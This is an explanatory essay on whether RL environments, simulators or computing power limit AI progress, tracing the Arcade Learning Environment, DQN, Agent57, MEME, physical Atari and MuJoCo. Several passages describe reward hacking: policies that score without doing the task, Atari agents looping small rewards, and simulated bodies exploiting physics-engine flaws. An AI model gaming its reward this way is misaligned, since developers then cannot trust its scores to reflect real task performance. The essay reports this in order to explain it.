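# Simulators, training environments and robot data as bottlenecks in AI progress

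## Learning by acting and why it needs an environment

Some AI systems take actions, such as playing games, moving robot arms, or operating a computer by clicking, typing and running code. These systems can learn by trial and error or by copying records of someone else doing the task. Trial and error requires an environment, a real or simulated world that changes in response to the system's actions. For many kinds of work, neither environments nor records existed until someone made them. Since 2025, a number of researchers and companies have argued that a shortage of environments is now what limits AI progress, while others think the limit is computing power.

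### The loop of trial and reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial, in which actions that lead to higher scores become more likely. In Pong, an early video game in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, the learning program receives an observation, which is the current picture on the screen. Its policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that chooses an action based on the observation. The policy gives each possible action a probability, say 30% for moving the paddle up and 70% for moving it down, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The game then advances by a frame and returns a new picture and a number called the reward, which is +1 if the ball has just passed the opponent, −1 if the program's paddle has missed it, and 0 otherwise. This repeats until the game ends, when a reset returns the game to a starting position. One complete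 attempt is called a rollout.

Rewards come late, which makes it hard to tell which actions earned them. A point won on frame 100 may be due entirely to a stroke on frame 60, but the +1 doesn't show which of the hundred actions was responsible. The simplest remedy is to judge every decision by whether the game was won. Suppose the policy plays 50 games of 300 decisions each and wins 10 of them. Training makes all 3,000 decisions in the won games slightly more likely and all 12,000 decisions in the lost games slightly less likely. This penalizes many good strokes because a later blunder lost the game. But good strokes occur more often in games that end well, so these errors average out over many thousands of games.

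In symbols, write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. A basic update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient is the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action just taken more probable. The factor $A_t$, the "advantage", measures how much better or worse the result was than usual, and it determines whether $\theta$ moves along the gradient or against it, and how far. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the steps small. The update changes how the policy plays, so in the basic version of the method its old games are out of date and it has to play new ones. An RL system therefore generates its own training data as it learns, and can do so only as fast as the environment runs.

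### Copying instead of trying

Language models avoided this problem for years because their data already existed. A model that learns to predict text reads documents that people wrote for other reasons and guesses each next token (a word or piece of a word). Each guess is corrected immediately, since the right answer is already in the file, and the guesses don't change the file. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Nobody had a comparable archive of robot movements or mouse clicks.

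Where someone does record such actions, usually those of people, imitation learning can train a policy to reproduce them. This resembles predicting text, except that what the policy sees next depends on what it has just done. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, this breaks the usual statistical assumption that training and test examples come independently from the same source. For example, recordings of a careful driver who never leaves the middle of the lane contain no examples of getting back from the verge. A policy that copies the driver will sooner or later drift a little, meet a view unlike anything in the recordings, and do worse there.

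Ross and colleagues' DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) addresses this problem directly. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the policy acts for itself, an expert labels the situations it reached with the actions it should have taken, and training starts again on the old and new examples together, for several rounds. This form of imitation works, but it needs an environment to act in and an expert available to label the new situations.

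The damage from drift depends on the kind of action. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, contrast discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, with continuous ones, such as the force on a joint. For discrete choices, earlier theory shows that the error in use exceeds the error in training by at most a polynomial in the number of steps, and sometimes not at all. For continuous actions, they prove that the error in use can grow exponentially, even in a physical system that settles by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The recordings contain too little information to tell which system the learner faces, and a policy that copies the expert well enough will destabilise one of the two.

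That is a worst case, and the same paper lists ways to avoid it. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better in its simulations, and even plain copying avoids the problem if the recordings vary enough around the expert's usual path. The proof also assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to actions. Methods that use this knowledge can avoid the problem, though they may need impractical amounts of computation. An accurate simulator (a program that computes how a world changes in response to actions) is one way to supply that knowledge. So simulators and recordings can partly substitute for each other, which matters when judging whether a field was short of either.

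There may also be a limit to what models can learn by imitation. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that a model that copies people can become competent at many tasks but probably can't go beyond what people already know, and that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out. Both are known for their work on RL, so their conclusion is unsurprising. Their best example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems, which began with around 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The checker served as both environment and grader, and few other activities have such a convenient tool.

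### What makes an environment useful

Suppose a policy needs 100 million decisions of practice. A robot that makes 10 decisions a second would need 10 million seconds, or about 116 days without a pause. A simulator that runs 100,000 decisions a second would need 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the reward was badly chosen, a researcher using the simulator can find out and start again the same day instead of months later.

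Running many copies in parallel speeds up learning with both robots and simulators, but robots cost much more to add. A hundred robots would cut the 116 days to about 28 hours, but somebody would have to buy, house and repair them. Adding a simulator just means running another copy of a program.

Training on a real robot also takes time for resets. If each rollout lasts 10 seconds, the 100 million decisions make up a million rollouts, and the cup has to be put back on the table after each one. At 20 seconds each, the resets add about 231 days to the original 116. A simulator resets by loading a saved state into memory.

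This speed is of little use if the scores are wrong. A task is a starting situation and a goal within an environment, and a grader is the program, model or person that scores an attempt at it. RL trains a policy to raise its score, so if the policy happens to find a way to score well without doing the task, training reinforces that behavior. This failure is known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, and found that resistance to reward hacking was the quality interviewees put first.

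Tasks also have to be of the right difficulty. Some popular training methods compare several attempts at the same task, and the policy learns nothing from the comparison if all of them fail or all succeed. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A policy that solves a task one time in 50 has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while a policy that solves it one time in 1,000 has about a 6% chance. A good collection of tasks therefore runs from easy to hard, so that some are always difficult but solvable as the policy improves. The tasks should also vary in other ways, because a policy trained on only one maze can do well by memorising the turns.

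The last quality is likeness to the real task, and this is where the qualities start to conflict. Simulating two paddles and a ball takes almost no computing, while simulating a hand folding a wet towel takes a great deal and may still be wrong. Silver and Sutton concede that RL agents mastered many games and other simulated problems without going on to master open-ended problems outside simulation. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many hastily made copies of websites offered for training, which were too buggy to use.

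The 17 minutes in the example cover only the simulation. Training also requires chips to choose 100,000 actions every second and keep updating the policy. If the simulator is fast enough, the chips can become the bottleneck.

### When a necessary input is a bottleneck

That last point needs a definition. A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most while the others stay fixed. Being necessary is a much weaker condition. Suppose a lab's chips can train on a million rollouts a week, but its simulators produce only 200,000. Doubling the simulators doubles the training, and doubling the chips does nothing. Once the lab has five times as many simulators the two are level, and beyond that point only more chips will help. Both inputs were necessary all along. (Real inputs are less rigid than this, since a better algorithm can get more out of the same rollouts, but the test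 is the same: raise one input by some proportion, hold the rest still, and see how much faster things go.)

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave Patel an example in which the environment was necessary and plentiful but was not the bottleneck. In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on its Universe project, on an agent meant to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse. The web pages and rewards were available, but the agent started with no knowledge and hit keys at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. If a task takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from 50 possibilities, random play succeeds about once in $10^{17}$ attempts. Karpathy now considers the effort far too early because the agent lacked pretrained knowledge, which is what a model learns, usually from text, images or video, before it learns to act. Developers today train computer-using agents on top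 of language models, with some success.

### Environments or computing power

Karpathy wrote in an August 2025 post on X, reproduced in the Bluesky thread *oh, this is a wild new take on AI development*, that internet text was what mattered in the era of pretraining, and conversations written by contract workers in the era of fine-tuning that followed. In the era of reinforcement learning, he argued, what matters is environments, because they let a model take actions and see the outcomes, so it can do better than it would by imitating experts. He saw the core problem as getting "a large, diverse, high quality set of environments".

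Karpathy wrote the post when the company Prime Intellect launched a public hub for creating and sharing environments, an idea he had been urging on people earlier that year, so his enthusiasm should be read with that in mind. The post ends with a reservation that people who quote it tend to leave out. Karpathy was "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", because he distrusted reward functions and suspected that people solve intellectual problems by some better method that nobody has properly invented yet. His optimism was about environments as places to practise, whatever learning method ends up using them. Barber and Denain go further and call making environments and tasks a key bottleneck, since a lab without good ones risks wasting the computing power it uses for RL. But many of their interviewees sell environments, and labs still spend far more on chips than on environments.

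*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, bluntly makes the rival claim that computing power sets the pace. It attributes the major recent gains in capability to increasing the computing power used for RL. Its main evidence is that OpenAI reportedly built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from further training alone. This does show that a bigger base model was not responsible. It is much weaker evidence about environments, because OpenAI and other labs were adding computing power and widening the range of training tasks over the same months, as Barber and Denain report of the tasks.

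An older argument stands behind the rival claim. In a 2019 essay, which The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises, Sutton held that the biggest advances come from massive computing power with little built-in human knowledge. This is the same Sutton who now calls for learning from experience, and I see no contradiction to explain away

Computing power needs data to work on, and an environment, unlike a fixed collection of text, can use more computing power to produce more data.

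Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) takes a middle position. It accepts that better environments probably drove a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025 and would continue to matter, but doubts that they were the most important factor. One reason is that AI companies constantly shift effort towards whatever gives the best returns, so effort moved into environments comes out of other work that was nearly as valuable. If companies do this well, the returns on all inputs stay close together and no single bottleneck stands out. The argument is weaker where an input takes years to build or where nobody has noticed that it is missing.

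Four questions help to settle which input was holding things up in a given case:

1. What was possible before the environment or dataset existed?
2. How soon did results follow it?
3. Did the same environment yield more once computing power, algorithms or pretrained knowledge grew?
4. What did it cost, and could someone have built it earlier?

Without a baseline from before its release, a new environment gets credit for things people could already do. If existing methods produce results soon after the release, that suggests only the environment was missing, although designers also tend to build environments that suit current methods. If results take several years, something else was probably missing too.

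Later gains in an unchanged environment are probably the most informative evidence, because they come close to an experiment. If scores rise while the game or simulator stays the same, the gain comes from something else that improved. Cost and timing are harder to interpret. If an environment was cheap and feasible ten years before anyone built it, people may have overlooked the one thing they needed, or they may have been right not to build it because no policy of the time could have learned anything in it.

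## Atari games and the first deep reinforcement learning agents

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console released in 1977. In 2012, researchers turned its games into environments for reinforcement learning, and within a few years these had become a standard test for the field. They are a useful first case because the games have barely changed since, while the agents (the programs that learn to play them) have improved enormously.

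### The Arcade Learning Environment

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted tasks that were varied, interesting to people and made by somebody else, so that their own preferences would not shape the test. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, they chose games for an old Atari console. Companies had published over 500 of these games, from shooters to sports and puzzles, and the console is simple, with a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory.

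The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is a layer of software around Stella, a free emulator that imitates the Atari console closely enough to run the original games. At each step the agent sends one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, including the centre, each with or without the fire button. It receives the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and a reward, usually the change in score since the last frame. The ALE also detects when a game has ended. All the games use the same interface, so an agent written for one can play the others. OpenAI Gym later applied the same idea to many other kinds of task.

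The console drew 60 frames a second, but the emulator can run at up to 6,000, so an agent can play up to a hundred times faster than a person. The ALE can also save the exact state of a game and return to it, which lets a planning program try out different moves from the same point before choosing one.

Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that researchers adjust their methods on five of the games and then test once on 50 others, drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. This guards against overfitting, in which researchers adjust a method to a particular set of games until its scores no longer show how well it would do on new ones. One of their own methods, which tried to pick out objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and much worse on the rest.

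Their first learning agents were weak. They used an established RL method called Sarsa, which estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as which colours appear in which part of the screen. After 5,000 practice games, these agents beat simple baselines such as random play or repeating one action in only 40 of 55 games. In a few games the best policy was to do nothing. In Tennis, for example, an agent could avoid losing points by never serving.

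Planning did far better than learning on the same games. In Asterix, the best learning agent scored 987 points, while a search program that used saved states to look ahead scored 290,700. The search program took about 15 seconds to choose each action, which made it too slow to be a practical player. But its results show that the games and the interface allowed high scores, and that the learning methods limited the agents' scores.

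### How DQN learns

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced hand-designed features with a convolutional network, a neural network that applies small learned pattern detectors across a whole picture. The team at DeepMind, then a London start-up, called the result a Deep Q-Network, or DQN.

The program first shrinks each screen to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It then stacks the last four screens together as one input, because a single still picture doesn't show which way the ball is moving. It chooses an action only on every fourth frame and repeats that action in between. (In Space Invaders it chooses on every third frame, because at four the blinking lasers became invisible.)

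For each possible action, the network outputs a Q-value. This is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, sets how much less. True Q-values have to agree with each other from one moment to the next:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

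The value of action $a$ in situation $s$ is the reward $r$ that follows at once, plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next situation $s'$. Q-learning starts with bad guesses and repeatedly adjusts them to agree better:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta) \,\right] \nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta)$$

The part in square brackets is the error, or the difference between the target and the current estimate. Suppose that in Pong the network gives "up" a value of 0.50. The agent moves up, no one scores, and the network estimates the best next action's value at 0.70. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 0.693, so the estimate was 0.193 too low and the update raises it. When the agent scores a point, updates like this one spread the point's value back, one decision at a time, to the stroke that earned it.

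The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but sometimes it acts at random to explore. Mnih and colleagues started with entirely random play and reduced the share of random actions to 10% over the first million frames.

Training a network on frames in the order they arrive works badly because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a small change in the policy can suddenly change what the agent sees. DQN addresses this with experience replay. It keeps the latest million experiences in memory, each consisting of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, and after every decision it trains on 32 of them picked at random. On average, each experience is used about 32 times before a newer one overwrites it. The basic policy update in the previous section has to discard old games, but Q-learning can reuse them because its target depends on the best next action,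 not the one the agent took. According to Google Research's 2015 post *From Pixels to Actions*, performance fell severely when the team switched replay off.

The symbol $\theta^-$ in the formula stands for a second, older copy of the network, called the target network. Without it, each update also shifts the target for the next update, and the estimates can repeatedly raise each other. The 2015 version of DQN therefore computes its targets with the older copy and refreshes that copy only periodically.

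### The results of 2013 and 2015

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on seven games for 10 million frames each, or about 46 hours of play at 60 frames a second if the count includes the frames between decisions. They used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each. They compared the results with an expert player's median score after about two hours on each game.

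Google Research's post gives the usual way to put different games on one scale:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches the human player. The last column below shows the 2013 scores converted with this formula.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear agent | DQN | Expert human | DQN, human = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
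| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |

DQN beat the expert in three games and the earlier linear agents in all seven. The mean of the seven numbers in the last column is 143, which sounds superhuman, but the median is 53, so the mean alone is misleading. DQN was very good at games that reward quick reactions and poor at those that require planning further ahead.

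DeepMind's fuller paper, published in *Nature* in February 2015, covered 49 games, with 200 million frames of play for each. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's level in 29 of them. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that other researchers then adopted 200 million frames as the standard amount of training so that they could compare their results with DQN's. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours, or 38.6 days, of continuous play. An emulator running at its full 6,000 frames a second would need a little over nine hours.

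### Did the games make DQN possible?

The DQN paper came out in December 2013, 17 months after Bellemare and colleagues drew up their list of games for the ALE in July 2012. Nearly everything in DQN's method was older than the ALE, which suggests that the games were the one missing piece. Convolutional networks and Q-learning both date from around 1989, and experience replay from the early 1990s. In 2005 Martin Riedmiller, later a member of the DQN team, published neural fitted Q iteration, which already trained a neural network to estimate Q-values. A backgammon program had reached a superhuman level by a similar method some 20 years before DQN.

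But 2012 was also the year that AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on graphics chips, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) places DQN one year after AlexNet. DQN used AlexNet's code for running convolutions on graphics chips, and its pictures are square because that code expected square inputs. Two things DQN needed, a set of games and a practical way to train networks on pictures, arrived within months of each other, so we can't tell from the 17 months which mattered more.

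Emulation probably took only around 2% of the DQN agent's training time. Mnih and colleagues report that 50,000 updates took about half an hour, or roughly 28 a second. With one update per decision and four frames per decision, the agent got through about 111 frames a second, while the emulator could run at up to 6,000. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different computers. An emulator twice as fast would probably have saved about 1% of the training time, while a graphics chip twice as fast might have come close to halving it. The DQN team had the agent skip frames because advancing the emulator takes much less computation than choosing an action.

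Methods had also limited progress. Riedmiller's 2005 version went through all its stored data at every step, so it slowed down as it played more. Theorists had shown in the 1990s that Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, meaning that its estimates grow without limit. Most researchers then kept to linear methods, which had better guarantees. Mnih and colleagues used a neural network without such guarantees and saw no divergence in any of their experiments. With an environment that is fast and costs little to run, researchers can find out in a few days of computing whether a theoretical problem occurs in practice.

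Someone could almost certainly have built the ALE earlier. Hobbyists had been writing Atari emulators since the 1990s, and a small academic group needed only to add an interface to one of them. It is harder to say what a release in 2002 would have achieved. The linear agents of 2012 suggest not much, but they may understate what was possible without deep networks. Machado and colleagues report results for a later linear agent, with better hand-designed features, that roughly matched DQN in several games. After 50 million frames it scored 4,173 in Asterix against DQN's 3,501, though it scored less than half as much as DQN in Beam Rider. Ten more years of work on features might have made considerable progress, but the people who designed the later agent's features could learn from DQN's network, which earlier researchers could not have done.

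The lack of a shared set of games was probably a bottleneck until 2012, but it was easy to fix. Almost as soon as the set existed, computing power and learning methods seem to have become the limits instead.

### Memorised games and sticky actions

The original console had no source of random numbers, so an emulated game starts in the same state every time, and the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence of button presses, without using the screen. This had already affected the 2013 comparison, where the only earlier method to beat DQN in any of the seven games was an evolutionary one in Space Invaders that depended on finding one such sequence.

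Machado and colleagues built an agent, the Brute, to test how well a program could play by memorisation alone. It records the result of every action sequence it tries, replays the best one so far, and occasionally changes an action at random to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

With their remedy, sticky actions, the emulator has a 25% chance on every frame of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. This delays a new action by a third of a frame on average, or about six thousandths of a second, which most players would never notice. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN's score went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. So DQN had learned to respond to what was on the screen, at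 least in the five games they tried, but high scores alone could not have shown this.

They found other problems in how people used the benchmark. Many researchers had dropped the rule about tuning on a separate set of games. Some adjusted their settings on every game they reported, and a few adjusted them for each game individually. Researchers also commonly reported the best policy from a whole training run, which hides agents that learn to play well and then forget how, as the linear agent did in Centipede. In some games, an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop while ignoring what a human player would consider the point of the game. This is a mild form of reward hacking, in which the agent exploits the game's original scoring system.

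### From 78 billion frames to two hours

By 2019 the best agents beat the human baseline in 51 or 52 of the 57 standard Atari games, but they barely learned anything in most of the rest. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes two reasons. In games like Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first reward, and an agent that explores at random almost never reaches it. In Skiing the agent receives its only reward at the end, with a five-second penalty for each gate it missed, so it has to work out which of its many early actions lost it time.

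Agent57 addresses the first problem by adding an internal reward whenever the agent reaches a situation unlike those it has seen, both in the current game and over its whole training. It addresses the second by raising the discount factor, $\gamma$. A reward 1,000 decisions away counts for about 0.004% of its full value at $\gamma = 0.99$, but about 90% at $\gamma = 0.9999$. However, high values of $\gamma$ make learning unstable in many other games, and too much internal reward hurts performance where game rewards are plentiful.

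Agent57 trains 32 policies together, each with its own weight on novelty and its own discount factor. Before each game, a simple program picks one of them, usually one that has scored well recently but occasionally another. In Skiing, the program soon settled on policies with high discount factors. In several other games, it began with policies that had a high weight on novelty and a low discount factor, then moved to ones with higher discount factors.

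Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to beat the human baseline in all 57 games. It passed the baseline in 51 of them within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for Skiing, which is about 41 years of play. A single emulator running as fast as it could would have taken 150 days, so the team ran many copies at once, which all sent their data to one shared memory. They acknowledge that the method relies on a great deal of computation. They also warn that the human scores may understate what people can do. Beating those scores is a decent sign of competence, but it doesn't mean an agent plays perfectly.

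Two years later, the same laboratory cut the amount of play needed to beat the human baseline in all 57 games by a factor of 200. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, started from Agent57 and reached that goal within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Their agent, MEME, trains all its policies on every experience, not only the policy that produced it. It also reuses old experiences more often and has a deeper network. The biggest gain came from combining two other changes. MEME computes its learning targets with the current network instead of an old copy, so information about a rare reward spreads faster, and it skips updates likely to make learning unstable.

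MEME beat the baseline in 54 of the 57 games with 200 million frames per game, the same amount DQN had in 2015. The games and the amount of play were the same, and the improvement came entirely from better algorithms and more computing per frame. This confirms that the environment did not hold Atari agents back after 2012.

Researchers try to use few frames, even though Atari frames are easy to generate, because Atari stands in for problems where experience is hard to collect, such as anything with a real robot. A test called Atari 100k takes this further and allows an agent only 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, a little under two hours of play. By 2023 an agent called BBF had reached superhuman scores on it. Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small allowance draws people towards games where exploration is easy, since it is unclear whether some of the hard ones can be learned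 from scratch in two hours.

John Carmack, who co-founded the games company id Software and now runs the AI company Keen Technologies, writes in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that the Atari 100k results come from games without sticky actions. Some of the agents that need the least play are also far too slow to choose their actions in real time. They use more computation to learn from less play, which makes sense for a robot only if it has time to wait for each decision.

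### What a solved benchmark is still good for

Most researchers now consider the ALE saturated, meaning that scores are so high that they learn little from further gains. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues for keeping it as a tool for finding out why methods work instead of as a contest. The games are familiar and varied, professional designers made them for people to enjoy and not to suit an algorithm, and others have extended them in many ways. Castro helped write some of the software around the benchmark and is hardly neutral, but the examples are good.

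Changing how many frames the agent skips or stacks has a large effect on DQN's Atari score. So does treating the loss of one life as the end of the game, and popular software packages differ in whether they do this by default. When Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, an improved version, on different subsets of the games, the ranking changed with the subset. One method reported to beat Rainbow on Atari 100k did clearly worse than a properly tuned Rainbow. Many of the small improvements reported over the years may therefore have come from better settings or a lucky choice of games. The gains from DQN to MEME are much too large to explain this way.

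Carmack thinks Atari is unsolved in more basic ways. An agent that learns one game and then spends a long time on others plays the first almost at random when it returns, although it relearns the game faster than it first learned it. Mastering dozens of games doesn't help it much with a new one either. Training on 200 million frames takes over a month of continuous play, while a student can reach a similar level in about an hour. Carmack concedes that this comparison is slightly unfair, because the student has years of experience of seeing and moving that the agent lacks.

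Carmack's team has also tested an agent on a physical console, where the game doesn't wait for each decision as it does in the emulator. In a 2025 demonstration, a laptop received images of the screen of an Atari 2600+, a modern version of the console, from a camera and used motors to move a real joystick. Surprisingly, the hardest part was reading the score, which serves as the agent's reward. The ALE supplies the reward directly, but a physical console requires a program that reads digits off the screen without mistakes. The team had to drop some games because the score wasn't always visible.

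*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) turned the demonstration into a kit that others can build for under $1,000. The games run in the ALE on a small computer with its own display, which shows the reward as a machine-readable tag beside the picture and so removes the score problem. The joystick moves about 165 milliseconds after the screen changes, which is similar to human reaction time. The agent improved at six games in about five and a half hours each, and the experiments ran for nearly 145 hours in total without human intervention.

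Getting that far took a lot of repair work that an emulator doesn't need. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out, and the robot's jerky movements damaged the joystick until the team smoothed them. The robot can also only play in real time, so the standard 200 million frames would take more than five weeks per game.

The team then moved the trained policies to a second robot with the same design and parts. Scores fell in all six games. In Pong, the policy still moved the paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In two of the games, the team let the agent keep learning on the new robot, and its play improved. They have not yet tested a policy trained only in the emulator, for hundreds of millions of frames, and they expect that its scores could fall even more when it is moved to a robot.

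## MuJoCo and OpenAI Gym: simulated bodies as a shared test

An Atari agent picks one of 18 joystick actions, but a robot has to choose a force for every joint, and each force can take any value within a range. DQN can't choose among these forces because it compares the values of all possible actions, and here there are infinitely many. Allowing only three settings per joint doesn't help much, since an arm with seven joints would still have 2,187 combinations. Researchers call this problem continuous control, and from about 2015 they mostly tested methods for it on simulated bodies in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics simulator.

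Atari's games already existed when researchers wanted them. For bodies, somebody first had to write the physics.

### What a physics engine computes

A physics engine is a simulator for moving objects. It divides time into short steps, typically between a thousandth and a hundredth of a second. At each step it takes the current joint positions and velocities and works out the next ones. The manual chapter MuJoCo's *Computation* gives the equation that the engine solves:

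$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{\top} f$$

Here $v$ holds the joint velocities and $\dot{v}$ the joint accelerations. The inertia matrix $M$ describes how strongly each joint resists acceleration and how moving one joint drags on the others. The term $c$ contains gravity and the forces that come from the motion itself, such as the outward pull on a swinging arm. The term $\tau$ contains the motor forces, which the policy chooses, and the forces from any springs and damping in the joints. The contact forces are $f$, and $J^{\top}$ converts them from pushes at the points of contact into forces on the joints.

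The engine uses the joint angles to place every part of the body, checks which parts touch something, and calculates $M$ and $c$. Next it finds the contact forces, which is the hard part, and uses them to solve for the accelerations. It then moves time forward by one step. If a knee turns at 1 radian per second and accelerates at 20 radians per second squared, then after a 0.01-second step it turns at 1.2 radians per second and has moved 0.012 radians.

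Before MuJoCo, as its *Overview* explains, robotics engines described a body by its joint angles, which kept the parts attached, but they handled contact badly or not at all. Game engines had newer, better contact methods, but they tracked each body part separately and kept correcting the parts to hold them together, which caused errors in complicated bodies. MuJoCo was the first general-purpose engine to combine joint angles with the newer contact methods.

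Game engines also simplify physics where a player won't notice, for example by ignoring gyroscopic forces. Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) point out in *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* that a learning program can quickly find and exploit such flaws. This is another form of reward hacking, in which a simulated body might learn to gain speed with no source of energy.

### How MuJoCo handles contact

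Contact is hard to simulate because it is sudden. A foot exerts no force on the floor until it touches, and then a large one almost at once. The older method treats the floor as a stiff spring with a damper. Suppose a 1 kg block falls at 2 metres per second and each step lasts 0.01 seconds. The block moves 2 cm per step, so it may be 1 cm inside the floor before the engine detects the contact. A spring stiff enough to let the resting block sink only a tenth of a millimetre would push with almost 1,000 newtons for a whole step, and the block would fly up at nearly 8 metres per second. Much shorter steps prevent this but slow the simulation.

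Most later engines instead required that the surfaces at each contact either press on each other or move apart, never both. With friction and many contacts, finding forces that obey this rule exactly is NP-hard, so in the worst case the computing time grows extremely fast with the number of contacts. Engines therefore relied on approximations, which their makers often documented poorly.

MuJoCo drops the strict rule. Todorov, in *Convex and analytically-invertible dynamics with contacts and constraints*, sets out the version that finds the contact impulses (force multiplied by time) by minimising

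$$\tfrac{1}{2} f^{\top}(A+R)f + f^{\top}(v^- - v^*)$$

In this version, $f$ stands for those impulses. The velocity $v^-$ is what each contact point would have at the next step without them, and $v^*$ is the velocity it should have. The matrix $A$ gives the change in velocity that each impulse causes, and $R$ adds a little softness. Surfaces can push but not pull, and sideways friction can't exceed the pressing force times a friction coefficient.

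For the falling block, $A$ is 1, $v^-$ is about −2.1 and $v^*$ can be 0. With $R$ at 0.01, the best impulse is 2.1/1.01, or about 2.08. The block ends the step moving down at 0.02 metres per second, so it has nearly stopped and doesn't bounce.

The expression is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has a single lowest point that simple methods reach quickly. For typical robots, ten passes over the contacts give an answer that is exact for practical purposes. Soft contact also lets the engine calculate backwards, from a movement to the forces that would produce it. This is impossible with perfectly rigid contact because different forces can produce the same result. A person leaning on a rigid wall, for example, stays still however hard they push. Planning programs can use the backward calculation to choose a movement first and then check whether the motors could produce it.

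*MuJoCo* (Todorov, Erez and Tassa, 2012) reports about 400,000 physics evaluations per second on a 12-core computer for a humanoid with 18 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and six contacts. Todorov's later version took 0.1 milliseconds to compute each step for a humanoid with 27 degrees of freedom and ten contacts. The simulation stayed stable when each step covered 10 milliseconds of simulated time, so one core of a desktop processor could simulate the body a hundred times faster than real time.

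MuJoCo's contact model produces some odd behaviour at small scales. Objects sink slightly into whatever they rest on, and an object has to rise a little before it can start to slide. The defence in MuJoCo's manual is that real materials also give a little, and that designers usually make the parts of a robot that touch things soft. That is reasonable, but Todorov concedes that every contact model in use is a rough description, and that people rarely check one against measurements of real contacts. Errors in the contact model matter a great deal when a policy is transferred to a real machine, though they hardly matter when two learning algorithms are compared in the same simulator.

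### Walkers as a test of algorithms

In 2015 two methods showed that neural networks could learn to control these bodies. John Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley developed one of them, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and used it to train networks to make the bodies swim, hop and walk. TRPO adjusts the policy directly, like the basic update described earlier, but limits how much each update can change it, so that one bad batch of practice can't ruin the policy.

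The other method, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), adapts DQN to continuous actions. One network outputs the forces to apply, and a second estimates their Q-value. Training adjusts the first network to raise the second's estimate, so the program never has to compare every possible action. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) solved more than 20 simulated tasks this way with the same network design and settings, nearly all within 2.5 million steps of experience. Two of MuJoCo's three creators, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa, were on the team.

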